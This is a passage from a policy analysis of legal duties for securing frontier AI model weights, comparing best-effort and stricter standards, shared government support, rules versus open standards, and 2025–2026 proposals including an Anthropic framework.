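**Best available effort** is the most plausible reading of the GDPR and NIS2 as they stand. Developers can comply with it, and the security it requires improves as technology does. But it places no limit on the remaining risk. If models become much more dangerous and security does not improve, the duty would allow a developer to keep weights that it knows a hostile state could take.

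**A duty at the level of science and technology** would limit that risk, as German law did for nuclear reactors. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes how such a system might work for AI. It borrows from the way American regulators approve new types of aircraft:

1. Before training a model above a certain size, the developer applies for an authorisation. It covers the model's details, a timeline, estimates of its future abilities and verified security measures.
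2. During training, the regulator lists the conditions for releasing the model, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one.
3. After training, the regulator checks the results and decides whether and how the developer may release the model.

Checking security before training is an advantage because the weights become worth stealing long before a product launch. Developers might evade the system by using models internally without permission, a risk acknowledged in the proposal.

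The effect of the duty depends on which attackers a developer must be able to stop. If it covered OC5 attackers, the regulator would have to refuse every application for frontier training today. Development might then move to countries without the rule, where the weights could be less secure. If the duty went only as far as OC4, some developers might qualify within a few years, and the prospect of refusal would give them a strong reason to build the necessary facilities.

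A milder version would restrict how a developer uses a model instead of banning it. If tests revealed that a finished model was unexpectedly dangerous, the developer could remove it from rented machines and store the remaining copies securely offline until better protection was ready. Nevo suggests small government prototypes could serve as emergency facilities for such models. Such a rule would make sense even now, because keeping weights offline is much easier than protecting them in use.

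**A shared duty** starts from the fact that a company lacks some of what it needs against a state. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that AI companies cannot secure such models alone. Governments could contribute in three areas:

- **Intelligence.** A developer cannot easily judge which states are targeting it, while an intelligence agency may know. Nevo proposes faster security clearances for key staff so that agencies can share classified warnings with them.
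- **Vetting.** A private employer cannot search government records for links to foreign services. Nevo notes that stricter screening might need exceptions to employment law, for which American nuclear regulation offers a precedent. In Europe, the GDPR itself restricts how private employers may use criminal records.
- **Facilities and technology.** Governments have experience with shielded buildings and tamper-resistant equipment. Nevo wants American agencies to license or release some of this technology to industry, though they have been reluctant to share it in the past.

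To work as law, the arrangement would have to divide responsibility clearly, or each side could blame the other after a theft. A developer would be in breach if it ignored a warning it had received, but not if it asked for vetting and never got it. It would still have to make up for the missing vetting where it could, perhaps by giving fewer people access.

This division would be easier to create in the United States than in the EU. Each EU member state remains responsible for its own national security, and the AI Office has no intelligence service. Most frontier developers are American, so the US government would provide their vetting and classified warnings, and European regulators might not be allowed to see the evidence. NIS2 is a modest start, because it already requires national incident response teams to send early warnings to the organisations it covers.

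The best arrangement for now is a duty of best available effort, with as much government help as possible. Legislators should also be able to forbid the use of models so dangerous that even a small chance of theft is unacceptable. They should decide in advance which abilities put a model in that class, because a developer with a finished model and waiting customers will find reasons to exclude it.

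### A fixed level or an open standard

A law that required SL3 or SL4 would remove some of the uncertainty. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for deciding how specific such a requirement should be. It treats rules and principles as two ends of a spectrum and sets out questions to answer about each requirement. The table applies five of these questions to weight security as it stands in 2026.

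| Question | Answer for model weights | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| How well do experts understand the risk? | Fairly well for criminals, poorly for top-priority state operations | Rules against criminals, an open standard against states |
| Is it clear which behaviour reduces the risk? | Yes for basic measures, no for isolating research | Rules for basic measures only |
| How important is legal certainty? | Very, since secure buildings and chips take years to plan | Rules |
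| Do developers' incentives match the public interest? | Only partly | Rules, or close oversight of an open standard |
| How often will the requirement need updating? | Every few months for some measures | An open standard, or rules that a regulator can change quickly |

Schuett and colleagues place security "somewhere in the middle of the spectrum". Security measures are complex and depend on how a company implements them, which makes general rules hard to write. But national security experts know a great deal about defending against states, so regulators and standards bodies could use their knowledge to write fairly detailed requirements.

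For frontier AI as a whole, they recommend starting with principles, supervising developers closely and adding rules as good practice emerges. Two of the assumptions they list for this advice fit weight security less well. They assume that many safety practices are still new, but encryption and hardware keys are not. They also assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, which is doubtful for shielded rooms or staff vetting. They write that a more rule-based approach might be better if their assumptions do not hold. Weight security is therefore ready for more rules than most other parts of AI safety.

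A statute could name the attacker that a developer has to plan for, as the Code of Practice does, which would be better than requiring a fixed security level. AI is already making RAND's 2024 list of SL3 measures out of date, and parts of the SL4 list might be impossible to carry out. A requirement based on the attacker would automatically become stricter as attackers gain better tools. However, an inspector could not use a checklist to verify compliance, so verification would require realistic tests.

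The most workable design would use all three tiers that Schuett and colleagues describe. Legislation would state the duty and require protection to match the danger. The regulator would specify which attackers a developer must plan for at each level of model capability, and review these requirements every year. Standards bodies would publish detailed measures, which developers could replace with equally effective ones. Developers would then know which attackers to design a data centre for, and legislators would not have to set technical details such as the size of a data cap.

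### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Few proposals have set a fixed security level. The March 2025 draft of the EU Code came closest, but the final version dropped its fixed levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap* sets a demanding target of OC4 for internal models, but its offer of government support makes that target more realistic than the draft Code's trigger for SL4. Under the draft Code, developers would have had to invent the missing measures alone.

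American officials have so far preferred technical standards to duties. The Foundation for American Innovation likewise recommends adding AI-specific requirements to a proven NIST baseline until a dedicated standard exists. Such standards will be useful whatever the law requires, because a regulator needs a published description of good security to compare developers against. But a voluntary standard does not solve the problem that developers bear only part of the harm.

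The most detailed proposal from a developer is the policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to maintain a security programme "robust to external and insider threats and scaled to the consequences of compromise". Regular simulated attacks would test the programme, and developers would report to a government agency the types of weakness found and their progress in fixing them.

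This is a fairly strong open standard. Its phrase "scaled to the consequences of compromise" resembles the European formula but does not mention cost. The proposal would also require a company to report any theft of its weights within 15 days, even if nobody was hurt, which would close the gap in California's law. Anthropic says it does not yet protect its weights against sophisticated insiders, so it might struggle to comply with the duty it proposes. That makes the proposal more credible as policy, since a company seeking only to protect itself would have asked for less.

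The enforcement provisions are weaker, because Anthropic recommends civil penalties for failing to carry out evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, but does not list inadequate security among the grounds. A developer could face a fine for misleading the public about its security, but perhaps not for the poor security itself. Legislators who adopt the proposal should add inadequate security as a ground.

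They should also build on Anthropic's suggestion of trials in which government agencies attack developers' systems, alone or together with the companies. In Nevo's quarterly exercises, the attackers would use unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and employees' credentials. If government hackers using these methods reached the weights within a few weeks, the developer and the regulator would know that the defences would not hold against a state. The regulator could then ask which available measure would have stopped them and why the developer had not adopted it.
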